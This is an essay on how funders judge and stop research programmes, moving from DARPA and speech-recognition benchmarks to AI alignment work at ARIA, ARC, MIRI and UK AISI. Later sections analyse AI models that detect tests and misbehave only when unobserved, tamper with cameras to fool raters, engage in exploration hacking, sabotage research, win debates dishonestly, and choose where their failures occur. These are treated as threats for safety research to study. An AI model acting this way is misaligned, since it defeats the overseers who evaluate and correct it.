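Reinhardt estimated that only 5% to 10% of programs produce transformative research, and that only about 10% of projects end early. Marginal Revolution quotes both figures without saying how many programs they are based on, so they are best treated as one informed observer's estimates. The first also depends a lot on what he considers transformative.

If these estimates are roughly right, DARPA uses its right to stop less often than its reputation suggests. At least 90% of programs fall short of transformative research, yet 90% of projects run to their planned end. Most work probably stops because it reaches its end date, as it did under Weaver's three-year grants. DARPA can therefore stop funding a program without anyone having to prove that it failed. Bonvillian and Van Atta, cited in *The DARPA Model*, explain that promising results can lead to a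 follow-on program, and that DARPA otherwise ends the work or changes its direction.

Reinhardt also writes that managers build high-risk programs out of lower-risk projects, which helps explain why so few projects end early. If a program needs five separate projects to succeed, and each has a 60% chance, the program's chance is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the manager funds two rival teams for each project, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 84%, and the program's chance rises to 0.84⁵, or about 42%. This only works if the teams fail for different reasons. Two teams that rely on the same mistaken method, as protein crystallographers did in the 1940s, would fail together.

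Elliott describes two main ways a program can fail. The manager may have misunderstood the problem or asked the wrong question, sometimes because the program came at the wrong time, or may have misjudged what was technically possible. As an example, he cites one of his own programs, in which he spent $10 million or $12 million over four years on software that extracted causes and effects from text. When large language models arrived, he replaced the software with a fine-tuned model, which worked as well on the first attempt and in some cases much better. The original plan had been reasonable, but he had not foreseen how fast the rest of the field would move.

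He also made mistakes as a manager of people. He learned more slowly than he would have liked that a program has to work as a social group as well as a technical plan. He also ran too many programs at once, and because he managed them so actively, he began to miss things.

Elliott says that DARPA tries to tolerate failure and would not be taking enough risks if none of its programs failed. He adds that very few fail completely, because programs that miss their goals often still advance a field in other ways. Both claims are plausible, but a manager could use them to excuse almost any result, although agreeing on a test at the start makes that harder.

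DARPA can lose much of what a program manager knows when the program ends. Ranka writes in *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* that the agency has to replace about 20% of its program managers each year. Cheney and Van Atta say it has a weak institutional memory. In AI, DARPA would support work for about five years, stop, and later start again, which could badly disrupt the researchers who depended on that support.

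The loss is smaller than the turnover suggests, because many managers come from the same small group of laboratories and universities and go back to them. DARPA also makes exceptions to its rule. Stuart Wolf, who started about a dozen programs on magnetic and quantum electronics, stayed for 12 years. Turnover also makes it easier to stop research, because a new manager has little reason to defend a predecessor's program.

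### A customer for the results

DARPA also has advantages that funders of basic science lack. Elliott points out that it has a clear mission, which helps managers decide which risks to take, and a built-in customer with a large budget. The US Department of Homeland Security once had a similar agency, which soon collapsed. People involved told him that the lack of a clear mission was a big part of the problem.

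The customer does not always want what DARPA offers. In the mid-1970s the agency asked aircraft makers for designs that would be far harder to see on radar. Most offered slight improvements, and by the summer of 1975 only Lockheed and Northrop had credible ideas for something better. Heilmeier refused to go ahead without the Air Force's support, but the Air Force saw little value in such an aircraft and had other priorities. Malcolm Currie, the Pentagon's head of research, got the Air Force's support by promising that the money would not come out of its existing programs. The prototype flew in 1977, and the Air Force received its first F-117A stealth fighter in 1981.

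AI companies are the obvious customers for alignment research, but a funder that wants them to adopt an expensive safety method has nobody like Currie with the authority to broker a deal. Studies of ARPA-E, a US energy agency based on DARPA, give a better idea of how the model works outside defence.

### Safeguarded AI as planned in 2024

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has applied a version of this model to AI safety. Its programme directors do much the same job as DARPA's program managers. ARIA committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme when it launched in April 2024, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024).

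*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within proven limits. First, AI would help experts write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of what counts as harm. AI would then search for a proof that a particular controller keeps the probability of harm below a set level, and a simple program would check the proof. Engineers would have to trust the checker, the model and the specification, but not the AI that found the proof.

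Heilmeier would have got good answers to several of his questions. The aim is easy to put in plain words, and Dalrymple explains clearly what is wrong with current practice. Testers can put a finite set of questions to a model, and skilled people can try to provoke bad behaviour, but if they find nothing, they have learned little about the cases they did not try. A proof could cover all of a very large set of conditions. Dalrymple thought this might work because a proof can be very hard to find and still easy to check. The likely users included grid operators and companies that run clinical trials, and full deployment in at least one field was supposed to bring benefits worth billions of pounds. The programme has a fixed budget and is due to end in 2027.

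The question about risks is harder to answer. Dalrymple named some of them, including misuse of the machine-learning work and specifications that ignore some of the people affected. But a proof about a model of the grid does not protect the real grid if the model leaves out something important. The thesis proposed having people audit the models and software monitor for surprises during use. These precautions are sensible, but nobody can know in advance how much the auditors will miss.

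Dalrymple had different tests for different parts of the programme. For the mathematical theory, he would look mainly at how much the researchers built on each other's work, and partly at subjective reviews. The LMB uses a similar proxy when it considers whether other groups have adopted a team's tools. The machine-learning team would have to do well on benchmarks designed by the groups working on applications. By the end, the programme was supposed to show an AI tool that beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow field.

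That answers Heilmeier's last question with a proper final test for a grid controller, but the programme's larger goal has no such test so far. Dalrymple hoped the programme would convince the world that developers could make very powerful AI safe in this way within 15 years, while keeping more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. A team could pass the final test and still provide almost no evidence for that claim, because nobody knows how to write a specification of harm for an AI system that can do any job.

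### What ARIA cancelled, and why

ARIA planned to spend £18 million of the budget on a single grant for machine learning. It paid up to five teams to prepare full proposals over three and a half months. It cancelled the competition in late 2025, shortly before the application deadline.

Dalrymple explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than expected, which meant that many of the abilities the grant was supposed to develop would probably soon exist without it. Dalrymple mentioned to two colleagues that the programme would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible so late in the process but quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved it on a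 call.

No team had missed a milestone. As with Elliott's program on causes and effects, the plan had become less useful because of progress elsewhere, and ARIA might never have learned this from the funded teams' reports. The decision to stop depended on a director who was following the field and had the authority to act. ARIA also kept the cost low by stopping before it had awarded the £18 million, although the teams that had prepared proposals lost the chance to win it.

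The reasoning looks sound so far. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann cites a test in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit on its own, a task the testers estimated would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools for writing and checking proofs, which any capable model could then use.

In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned call for applications in fields such as energy and supply chains. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and this proved wrong. The demonstrations were meant to show a safer way to release such AI, so they had lost some of their purpose. Ammann's related reason is that countries had become less likely to agree on a gatekeeper system in time. ARIA let existing application projects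 run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few of the best.

Dalrymple had written these assumptions down in 2024, which helped ARIA see that some of the reasons for the plan no longer held, even though it had no test result showing that the approach had failed. Any alignment team could list its assumptions at the start of a project and check them every few months.

Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as programme director. Ammann had worked on the programme since before it began, so ARIA avoided most of the loss of knowledge that DARPA accepts when a manager leaves.

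The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is asking teams to build important security software with machine-checked proofs that it has certain properties. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system they produce. There is good evidence that this can work, because verified software from HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme, withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

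Teams will get much faster and clearer feedback than under the 2024 plan. ARIA's main reason for the change is urgency, since AI is making skilled cyberattacks available to more people, but Dalrymple also mentioned the faster feedback. The programme has moved towards results it can demonstrate, as critics of milestones would predict. Secure software would be valuable and would limit the damage a hostile AI system could do, but it would not make the system less hostile. Ammann lists as an open question whether leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030, and a failed attack on a verified firewall cannot show whether they will.

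## Speech recognition: how a field without a benchmark was given one

In the 1960s, speech recognition researchers had no common way to compare their systems. By the 1990s, nearly all researchers in the field used shared tests that were scored automatically. DARPA's managers brought about much of this change deliberately, so the field's history offers some evidence on whether a manager should create a measure where none exists.

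### Pierce's letter

In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. He argued that people follow speech largely by guessing from what they already know, so a machine that typed whatever anyone said would need something like a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. Furui's (古井, 2015) *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a Japanese essay that borrows the letter's title, gives the example of a noisy train, where a native speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce put the accuracy of existing machines at about 95% for a few speakers and a small vocabulary, and saw no profitable use for them.

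He also attacked the way people in the field worked. He wrote that the typical researcher builds a complicated machine that achieves almost nothing or "flops in an obscure way". The work is slow and expensive but produces no reliable knowledge, which makes it "an experience, not an experiment". He added that the subject's glamour attracts funds and blinds both those who give them and those who receive them. If he was right, funders could not tell progress from salesmanship, and even honest researchers might not be able to. Even the 95% figure meant little, because laboratories used different words, speakers and rooms, so one team's 95% could be a worse result than another's 80%.

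According to Furui, the letter led to a judgment that the research was pointless, and Bell Labs stopped it. A visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it a few years later. The linguist Mark Liberman also blames Pierce for a longer drought in US funding for speech recognition and machine translation, from 1975 to 1986. That claim is harder to accept in full, because DARPA began a large speech program two years after the letter and ended it amid an argument about testing.

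Pierce was right about the field's methods but too pessimistic about its prospects. By 1997 people could buy dictation software with a vocabulary of 23,000 words, though it had nothing like a native speaker's intelligence. If a field cannot demonstrate progress, a manager has good reason to ask for better evidence but little reason to conclude that the goal is out of reach.

### The targets of 1971

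Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research program in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) recounts that he wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, including the AI researcher Allen Newell, recommended 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned another five-year project after that.

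The advisers set numerical goals, which Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* lists alongside his team's results. A system had to accept connected speech, without pauses between the words, from many speakers, and get the meaning right more than 90% of the time. It could take no more than a few times as long as the speech itself, on a computer that ran 100 million instructions a second. The advisers allowed five years for this, although almost nobody had experience with connected speech.

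Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University faced 10 to 15 design decisions, each with several plausible options, so there were at least a million possible systems. The choices affected each other, so the group could not test them one at a time. Instead, it built a series of complete systems that it expected to throw away. The first, Hearsay-I, ran in 1972 and got 45% of words wrong over a range of tasks. Dragon, in 1974, was more accurate but five to ten times slower. Harpy, in 1976, combined the best features of both. Like Dragon, it held all the permitted sentences in one network, but at each step it followed only the paths that looked nearly as good as the best one, which saved a great deal of computing.

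Harpy beat the targets. On a document-retrieval task with a 1,011-word vocabulary, it got the meaning wrong 5% of the time and ran about ten times faster than the goal required. Reddy called the effort one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget. He was describing his own work, but the National Research Council concludes that Harpy came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them.

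DARPA ended the program anyway and did not fund the second five years. Nobody had worked out at the start exactly how to test the systems, and people at DARPA and in the field disagreed about how the tests had gone. Some of DARPA's own research managers thought the program had failed. Reddy's other results left room for that view, since a manager who had hoped for a machine that anyone could talk to might reasonably have been disappointed. Harpy relied on sound patterns fitted to each speaker. On strings of digits, its error rate was 2% with those patterns, 7% with general ones, and as high as 11% over a telephone.

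The program had precise targets, but without an agreed test procedure, nobody could use them to settle the argument. DARPA's later evaluators avoided this problem with CALO by writing the procedure down first.

### Shared data and regular tests

DARPA returned to speech recognition on a large scale in 1984. Because of the earlier dispute, its managers and the researchers they funded now agreed in detail on how to evaluate the systems. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) give much of the credit for the revival to Charles Wayne, a DARPA program manager. Church worked on language technology at the time, so the survey is partly a memoir.

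Wayne's approach became known as the common task method. DARPA chose a task and a performance target, then paid for recordings with written transcripts, which every team used to build its system. The National Bureau of Standards, later renamed NIST, kept back other recordings that no team had heard. The teams ran their systems on these recordings, and a program scored the output against the transcripts. Everyone then met to compare scores and explain their methods. In 1992 a DARPA grant helped found the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes such recordings to researchers generally.

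Neither side liked the idea at first, according to Liberman's account, which Church and Hestness repeat. Some of the intended customers in government thought that "you can not turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure", and researchers compared the tests to being back in first grade. But Church and Hestness think no other sort of program could have won funding at the time, at least in America.

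### How word error rate works

The standard score in speech recognition is word error rate. A person first transcribes the recording. A program then lines up the system's output with that transcript in whichever way needs the fewest corrections, and counts three kinds of mistake: words the system replaced with others (S, for substitutions), words it missed (D, for deletions) and words it added (I, for insertions). It divides the total by the number of words in the transcript (N):

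WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the speaker said "call the new office in Boston before noon" and the system wrote "call a new office Boston before the noon". The system replaced "the" with "a", missed "in", and added "the" before "noon". It made three mistakes and the speaker said eight words, so the word error rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. A system that adds a lot of words can score above 100%.

A person has to transcribe the recording only once. After that, any team can score any number of systems on it with almost no extra effort, and two teams that disagree about everything else will get the same score for the same system.

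Scores from different years are hard to compare because the tasks became harder. Harpy got 3% of words wrong in 1976. In 1989 Sphinx, a later system from Carnegie Mellon, got 6% wrong with a vocabulary of about the same size, but it could recognize speakers it had not been trained on. As systems improved, researchers also took on harder material, such as Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. According to Church and Hestness, by 2019 several companies were reporting error rates on Switchboard as low as the rates at which human transcribers disagree with each other. The two doubted that this made the machines as good as people, because machines make mistakes that no person would.

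### What the field gained

Researchers got much faster feedback. Some had objected to being tested twice a year, but they were soon testing themselves every hour. A junior researcher could find out whether an idea had helped without waiting for a supervisor's opinion.

Newcomers could also take part more easily. AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI entered the evaluations alongside DARPA's contractors, and many groups joined without any funding. A good score counted whatever school of thought its author belonged to. In the neighbouring field of computational linguistics, by contrast, Church remembers reviewers giving high marks to papers from their own school and low marks to the rest. Kuhn described the same difficulty among the early students of electricity. The benchmark gave people who disagreed about theory a result they could all accept, though it did not resolve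 their disputes.

A public score protected funders, and to some extent researchers, from hype. Church recalls that during the AI boom of the late 1970s, each proposal had to promise more than the last, so researchers declared the old problems solved and moved on to more ambitious ones. In 1988 he was nervous about presenting a program that labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on, because people had told him that problem was already solved. But the audience was pleased to see a program that worked and could stand up to a credible evaluation.

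The tests also let weak methods disappear without a manager having to cancel them. Everyone could see which methods had done badly, and the National Research Council reports that the participants quickly adopted the most successful ones.

### What it cost

But the National Research Council adds that the evaluations may have narrowed the range of approaches people tried, and that critics saw them as a retreat from basic research. Church came to a similar view about the wider field of language technology. In 1993 he and his colleagues started a workshop to make room for research based on data, wanting only "a seat at the table". They succeeded so well that he later complained there was "no longer much room for anything else". He and Hestness think reviewers now care too much about the numbers and too little about why a method works.

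Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, warn that chasing record scores squeezes out collaboration with other disciplines and could lead to claims of superhuman performance, followed by another collapse in funding. A benchmark can therefore encourage some exaggerated claims even while it protects funders from others.

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that when a field judges all work by one score, it loses more of the ideas whose value appears late. Some ideas turn out to be valuable for a purpose their inventors never considered, as graphics chips did when researchers used them to train neural networks, but they have to survive until someone finds the new use. Fewer survive under a single score because a new method must compete at once with rivals that have had years of tuning. Lotfi and colleagues call this effect a tax on late-blooming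 ideas.

Their examples are suggestive but do not show how large the tax is. Researchers had tried translating with neural networks by 1997, yet older statistical methods dominated until the mid-2010s. Lotfi and colleagues accept that the neural systems also needed more data, better training methods and faster computers, and that benchmarks eventually confirmed the systems' worth. The wait might have been nearly as long without benchmarks. They also cite the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, a way of training a program to produce realistic images. The paper did not claim to beat existing methods and one reviewer had doubts, but the conference accepted it.

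The 1971 program may be a better example. James Baker's Dragon used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the observable result of a chain of hidden states and assigns a probability to each step. Harpy met the targets without those probabilities, and Reddy noted that the later Carnegie Mellon systems did not use the Markov model. Yet the National Research Council traces the leading dictation software of the late 1990s directly to Baker's work. The idea survived partly because Baker and his wife Janet, who had developed it together, took it to IBM, which kept investing in speech recognition after DARPA stopped. They later founded their own company. If every funder had relied on the 1976 scores, the method might have taken much longer to return.

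Managers can reduce this risk without giving up the benchmark. Lotfi and colleagues propose using several kinds of evaluation, funding some work for long periods, and protecting places to publish results that nobody can yet compare. IBM's separate budget gave the Bakers similar protection, though nobody had planned it.

### Why the score could be trusted

The common task method worked in speech recognition because word error rate tracked what users wanted. Someone who dictates a letter wants the right words on the page, so a system that gets fewer words wrong is nearly always more useful. The match was never exact, because word error rate counts writing "Austin" for "Boston" the same as writing "a" for "the", although only the first error would send a traveller to the wrong city.

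Jack Godfrey, who helped create Switchboard, noticed a larger mismatch. Systems did much better on standard tests than on the tasks that government and industry cared about. Church and Hestness blame the common assumption that test material will resemble training material, when users keep bringing new topics and words. Sponsors could discover the mismatch by trying the systems, because speakers can see which of their words are wrong. Experience with real users could therefore correct the measure, and funders responded by encouraging work on unfamiliar languages and on adapting systems to new subjects.

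Optimizing for a score does not always make it a worse measure. Church and Hestness describe how researchers began automatically tuning translation programs to raise BLEU, a score that compares a program's translation with human ones. The tuning worked remarkably well, although one would have expected it to produce bad translations that happened to score well.

It is much less clear that any score for alignment would hold up in this way. Lotfi and colleagues point out that people have to decide through deliberation what counts as an aligned or safe system, and that nobody has established that better benchmark results mean real progress towards one. Even if everyone agreed on a definition, a capable AI model might detect signs that it is in a test and behave differently. Speech researchers never had this problem, because a speech recogniser in 1989 processed a recording the same way whether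 it came from NIST or a customer.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it does not recognise as tests, and never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 95% of tests, evaluators will see it misbehave in 0.05 × 20% = 1% of tests. Now suppose a new training method leaves its behaviour in ordinary use unchanged but helps it recognise 99% of tests. The measured rate falls to 0.2%. A public ranking would show this as a fivefold improvement, although users would be no safer.

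Held-out tests, which stopped speech teams from memorising the answers, would not solve this, because a model can detect that it is being tested even when the test is new. Hourly testing could make it worse, because a team that keeps every change that lowers the score will also keep changes that only make the model better at detecting evaluations. Users may not be able to correct the measure, since a model that hides a flaw from its testers can also hide it from users.

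A manager can still use a benchmark for the parts of alignment where failures are easy to see in ordinary use. For hidden flaws, a score of the model's behaviour is much weaker evidence. This is one reason to score the investigators instead, as Anthropic does in auditing games, where it plants a flaw in a model and sees who can find it.

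## Alignment theory groups: judging ideas that cannot yet be tested

Some alignment researchers work on methods for AI systems more capable than any they can study, so they cannot run the experiment that would show whether a method works. Much of this work is what Carlsmith calls conceptual research. Three organizations have managed such work in different ways. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, tried to refute each idea by argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, relied on its leaders' judgment and eventually gave up its main line of research. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, writes out the argument that would show a system is safe and pays people to fill the gaps in that argument.

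### Propose and refute

Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) describes a routine of two alternating steps. First he thinks of a way to train AI that might avoid "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. Then he tries to tell a plausible story in which the method produces such an AI anyway, or produces one that cannot compete with systems that less careful developers build. If he finds a story, he rules the method out, even if the events in the story are unlikely, and looks for a better method. Researchers often call this "builder-breaker" and give the two steps to different people.

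Christiano looks for the worst case because most safety methods depend on facts that nobody knows yet, such as what large neural networks learn and how they generalize. A method that survived every plausible story would work however those facts turned out. This standard is very hard to meet, but it makes feedback faster because thinking of one way a method could fail is often easier than working out how it would behave in practice. A junior researcher can therefore learn what is wrong with an idea in an afternoon.

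He compares the routine to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn part of a secret and gradually worked toward precise definitions. The comparison is encouraging, but cryptographers soon had those definitions, and he admits that alignment researchers still can't state their problem precisely.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

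Christiano's main example starts with an AI that watches the world through cameras. It predicts what the cameras would show for each plan it might follow. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks the plan whose video it expects them to rate highest.

The breaker points out that the AI may understand the world better than the raters do. A plan might include secretly tampering with the cameras so that the video looks wonderful whatever is really happening. The raters would then rate that plan above every plan that leaves the cameras alone.

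The builder next proposes giving the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed. Debate between AI systems is one such method. But the AI's picture of the world also covers things that no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer. It formed that picture through a search far larger than any assistant could repeat, so the assistants cannot break the reasoning into steps that people can check. Nobody therefore has a way to extract the information that would reveal the tampering, even though the AI has it.

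The builder next proposes to search only for models of the world that people can understand, and to choose one that lets people predict the videos. People could then use that model to check whether someone had hacked the cameras. The breaker imagines a model that describes the world atom by atom. People could predict every pixel from it, but it would contain nothing about cameras or hacking. Adding facts about them would make the model more complicated without improving its predictions, so the search would leave them out.

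Christiano found a contradiction in this last story, because a computer cannot simulate every atom of a world that includes the computer itself. But the story still worked if the AI used a simpler model built from concepts unfamiliar to people, so he went back to improving the proposal.

The routine gives a researcher something specific to work on after each failure, and it requires the breaker's stories to be plausible. Its weak point is deciding what counts as plausible. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano how he knew when a story was compelling enough to justify looking for a new method. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves otherwise. This standard suits a search for a method that works in the worst case, but a manager who applied it to every project would have to stop nearly all of them. Those would include training on human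 ratings, which fails in the first round but became the main alignment technique in commercial AI.

Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. His second "victory condition" was to combine the failure stories into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible without some further assumption, so a project could produce something useful even if every proposal failed. He also gave roughly even odds that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter, and he wanted theoretical and empirical research to go on in parallel.

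ARC named the problem in this example "eliciting latent knowledge", and in early 2022 it offered prizes for proposals. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, even though it had counterexamples to the main approaches. Paying for an idea that fails makes sense if the failure is new, because other researchers can then rule out a family of methods. Prizes are also a cheap way to find people who are good at this kind of thinking.

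### ARC's narrower goal

ARC has since moved to a much more specific problem. In ARC (2025), one of its researchers reported the fastest conceptual and theoretical progress he had seen since he first interned there in 2022. He credited most of this progress to a new goal of beating random sampling at understanding what a neural network will do.

Sampling means running a model on many inputs and counting how often it does something bad. A tester who tries a million inputs will probably miss a failure that happens once in a billion. ARC wants to estimate the failure rate from the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

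A 2026 overview by a member of ARC's staff illustrates the difference with prime factors. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 20. Sampling gives an estimate of 20/1,000, or 0.02, on the assumption that the unchecked numbers are like the checked ones. The alternative is to start by assuming that +1 and −1 are equally common and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. Each unchecked number then counts as zero, and the estimate is 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002.

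The starting assumption could be wrong, but ARC is betting that whenever such an assumption fails, someone can find a reason and build it into the estimate. With such an estimator, a model that behaved well in 1,000 tests would get no credit for untested situations unless something in its weights justified it.

In 2026 ARC achieved this for one simple type of network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method that estimates the average output of wide networks with random weights more accurately than sampling does, without running the networks. These networks are untrained, so they have no learned behavior that could be hidden. ARC compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction and expects the next step, trained networks, to be much harder. It acknowledges that the method will have no practical use until it works on trained networks.

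The narrower problem can be scored. ARC started a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds. Entrants do not have to persuade anyone that a theory is right, and at least one left almost all of the research to AI models. Part of a conceptual programme has become "number-go-up" work, but a better score on random networks would not show that the whole programme is on the right track.

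The other parts of ARC's work have gaps, according to the staff overview. ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning the structure of a trained network into better estimates. It has spent very little time on realistic inputs or on what behaviour to reward. Nobody has managed to state precisely how to detect a model that gets good results for the wrong reasons (the hacked-camera problem), and that work is mostly on hold.

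The overview also says that continued failure to find good simple examples for trained networks would be "a huge red flag". This gives ARC's managers a reason to stop, chosen before the results came in, though it would be more useful with a date attached.

### MIRI's decision to stop

MIRI began a new research push in 2017 and kept most of the work private. In December 2020 its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the push had "largely failed" (quoted in MIRI, 2024). Soares meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in the research to keep it as their main effort.

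The evidence was therefore the judgment of two people who knew the work well, after about three years of slow progress. Their judgment deserves some weight because they had chosen the research themselves and had good reason to defend it. Weaver's admission that much of his spending had failed his own test is credible for the same reason. But outsiders could not check their judgment against the research, and a loss of hope does not explain what went wrong. Christiano's second victory condition requires a researcher who gives up to explain the obstacle in a way that others can use.

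MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* announced a larger change. The organization's top priority was now public communication and policy. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time.

In 2020 Soares had given up on a particular line of research, whereas the 2024 decision compared the speed of the whole field with the speed of AI development. Someone could think alignment research was going well and still agree with the 2024 decision if they thought AI was improving faster. The decision was based on two forecasts, one about technology and one about politics, and no result from MIRI's own research could have settled either.

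In December 2024, a member of MIRI's communications staff wrote in reply to a forum post by Roko that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before", and had a new team working on technical questions of governance.

Not defining itself by a theory probably helped MIRI. Its leaders describe it as people who care about humanity's future and share some loose intuitions about AI, and its stated policy is to drop a strategy that turns out to be wrong. An organization set up to pursue one approach would have had to close or pretend that the approach was still promising.

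Other people who think time is short have kept working on theory. In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at UK AISI, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow AI development was "now". He was then starting a new theory organization. He expects most of his research bets to be uncertain, and he thinks proof of a serious obstacle would itself be a reason for companies and governments to act.

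### Writing the safety argument first

UK AISI's approach starts from a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In May 2025 its Alignment Team proposed sketching such arguments before anyone could complete them, so that researchers could see which steps lacked support. The team thought researchers struggled to tell which problems mattered most, because the value of one project depends on what everyone else is doing. It also thought they tended to choose problems that were theoretically appealing or easy to study by experiment, and neglected others that must be solved to make a system safe.

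The team's main example comes from *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which describes a hypothetical company that uses a slightly superhuman AI agent for its own AI research. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by inventing results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, does one or two weeks of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

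The developers train the agent through debate. One AI player breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. Human judgments on the smallest claims determine the rewards. To show that the agent is safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
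3. The fraction stays small after deployment, because training continues.
4. That many wrong answers cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues divide each claim into smaller ones until they reach something that evidence could support, though in some places they have no evidence. The first claim could fail through "exploration hacking", in which an AI avoids trying certain winning moves so that training does not reinforce them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument that it wants to keep hidden from people. The researchers believe this is the main way training could go wrong, but they call that belief "mostly a hunch" and leave the box for evidence blank. They also have no reliable way to rule out exploration hacking.

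An experiment revealed a problem with the second claim. As Irving tells it, Beth Barnes ran debates at OpenAI in which people argued about physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. She quickly found and fixed several flaws in the rules, but could not fix one. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument whose error neither side could find. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one would reply that anyone who knew of a mistake should be able to point to it.

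A fairly cheap experiment with human volunteers found a serious flaw in a plan for superhuman AI. In 2025 Buhl and colleagues hoped that a new form of debate would make such arguments a losing strategy. Researchers have since published it, but in June 2026 Irving told 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution. The new form also works well only if small changes in the estimated probabilities do not change the final answer, and the sketch has no evidence for that either.

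The fourth claim depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose at most 1 in 1,000 of the agent's actions are bad, it takes 2,000 actions between resets, and sabotage requires 20 bad actions in one session. The agent would average at most two bad actions per session, but it could still take 20 in one session out of ten if it behaved perfectly in the other nine. UK AISI recognises that the worst case is a model that can choose where its failures occur.

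### Paying people to fill the gaps

UK AISI turned many of these gaps into separate problems. To study exploration hacking, researchers could train models to do it and then test ways of preventing it. They could also freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly fell, it had probably not been holding back. To make the answers stable, theorists could try to adapt existing theorems that turn unstable computations into stable ones.

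A mathematician can work on that last problem without believing in debate or knowing the rest of the safety case. This is the main attraction for a funder, because it brings in people who would never have joined an alignment group. Weaver hoped for something similar when he paid physicists and chemists to work on biology. The risk is that the safety case changes and no longer needs the answer, even if the answer is correct.

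The Alignment Project, UK AISI's fund for alignment research, opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Assessors scored them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, team capability and whether anyone could act on the results. They shortlisted 101, and the institute's staff helped those applicants explain how their work would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a board then chose 60, about one in 13 of all applications.

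By February 2026 the fund had £27 million, an average of about £450,000 a project. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, and ARIA, which runs Safeguarded AI, is also a funder.

The projects range well beyond debate. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems, and a group at Stanford is testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Both could be useful, but when UK AISI announced them, it did not explain which gap in a safety argument each would fill. Without that explanation, the fund is closer to an ordinary grant programme with a broad theme.

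The awards are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge the research. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round in the summer of 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now tells applicants that a similar programme is unlikely this year. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

Several members of the Alignment Team, including Irving, left in June 2026 to found Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* shows how much more money is now available. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation, and it is several times the size of the Alignment Project.

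Of that grant, $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Both are easier to check than theoretical progress, so they are understandable conditions for a funder to set. But Resolution could meet them without learning anything about alignment.

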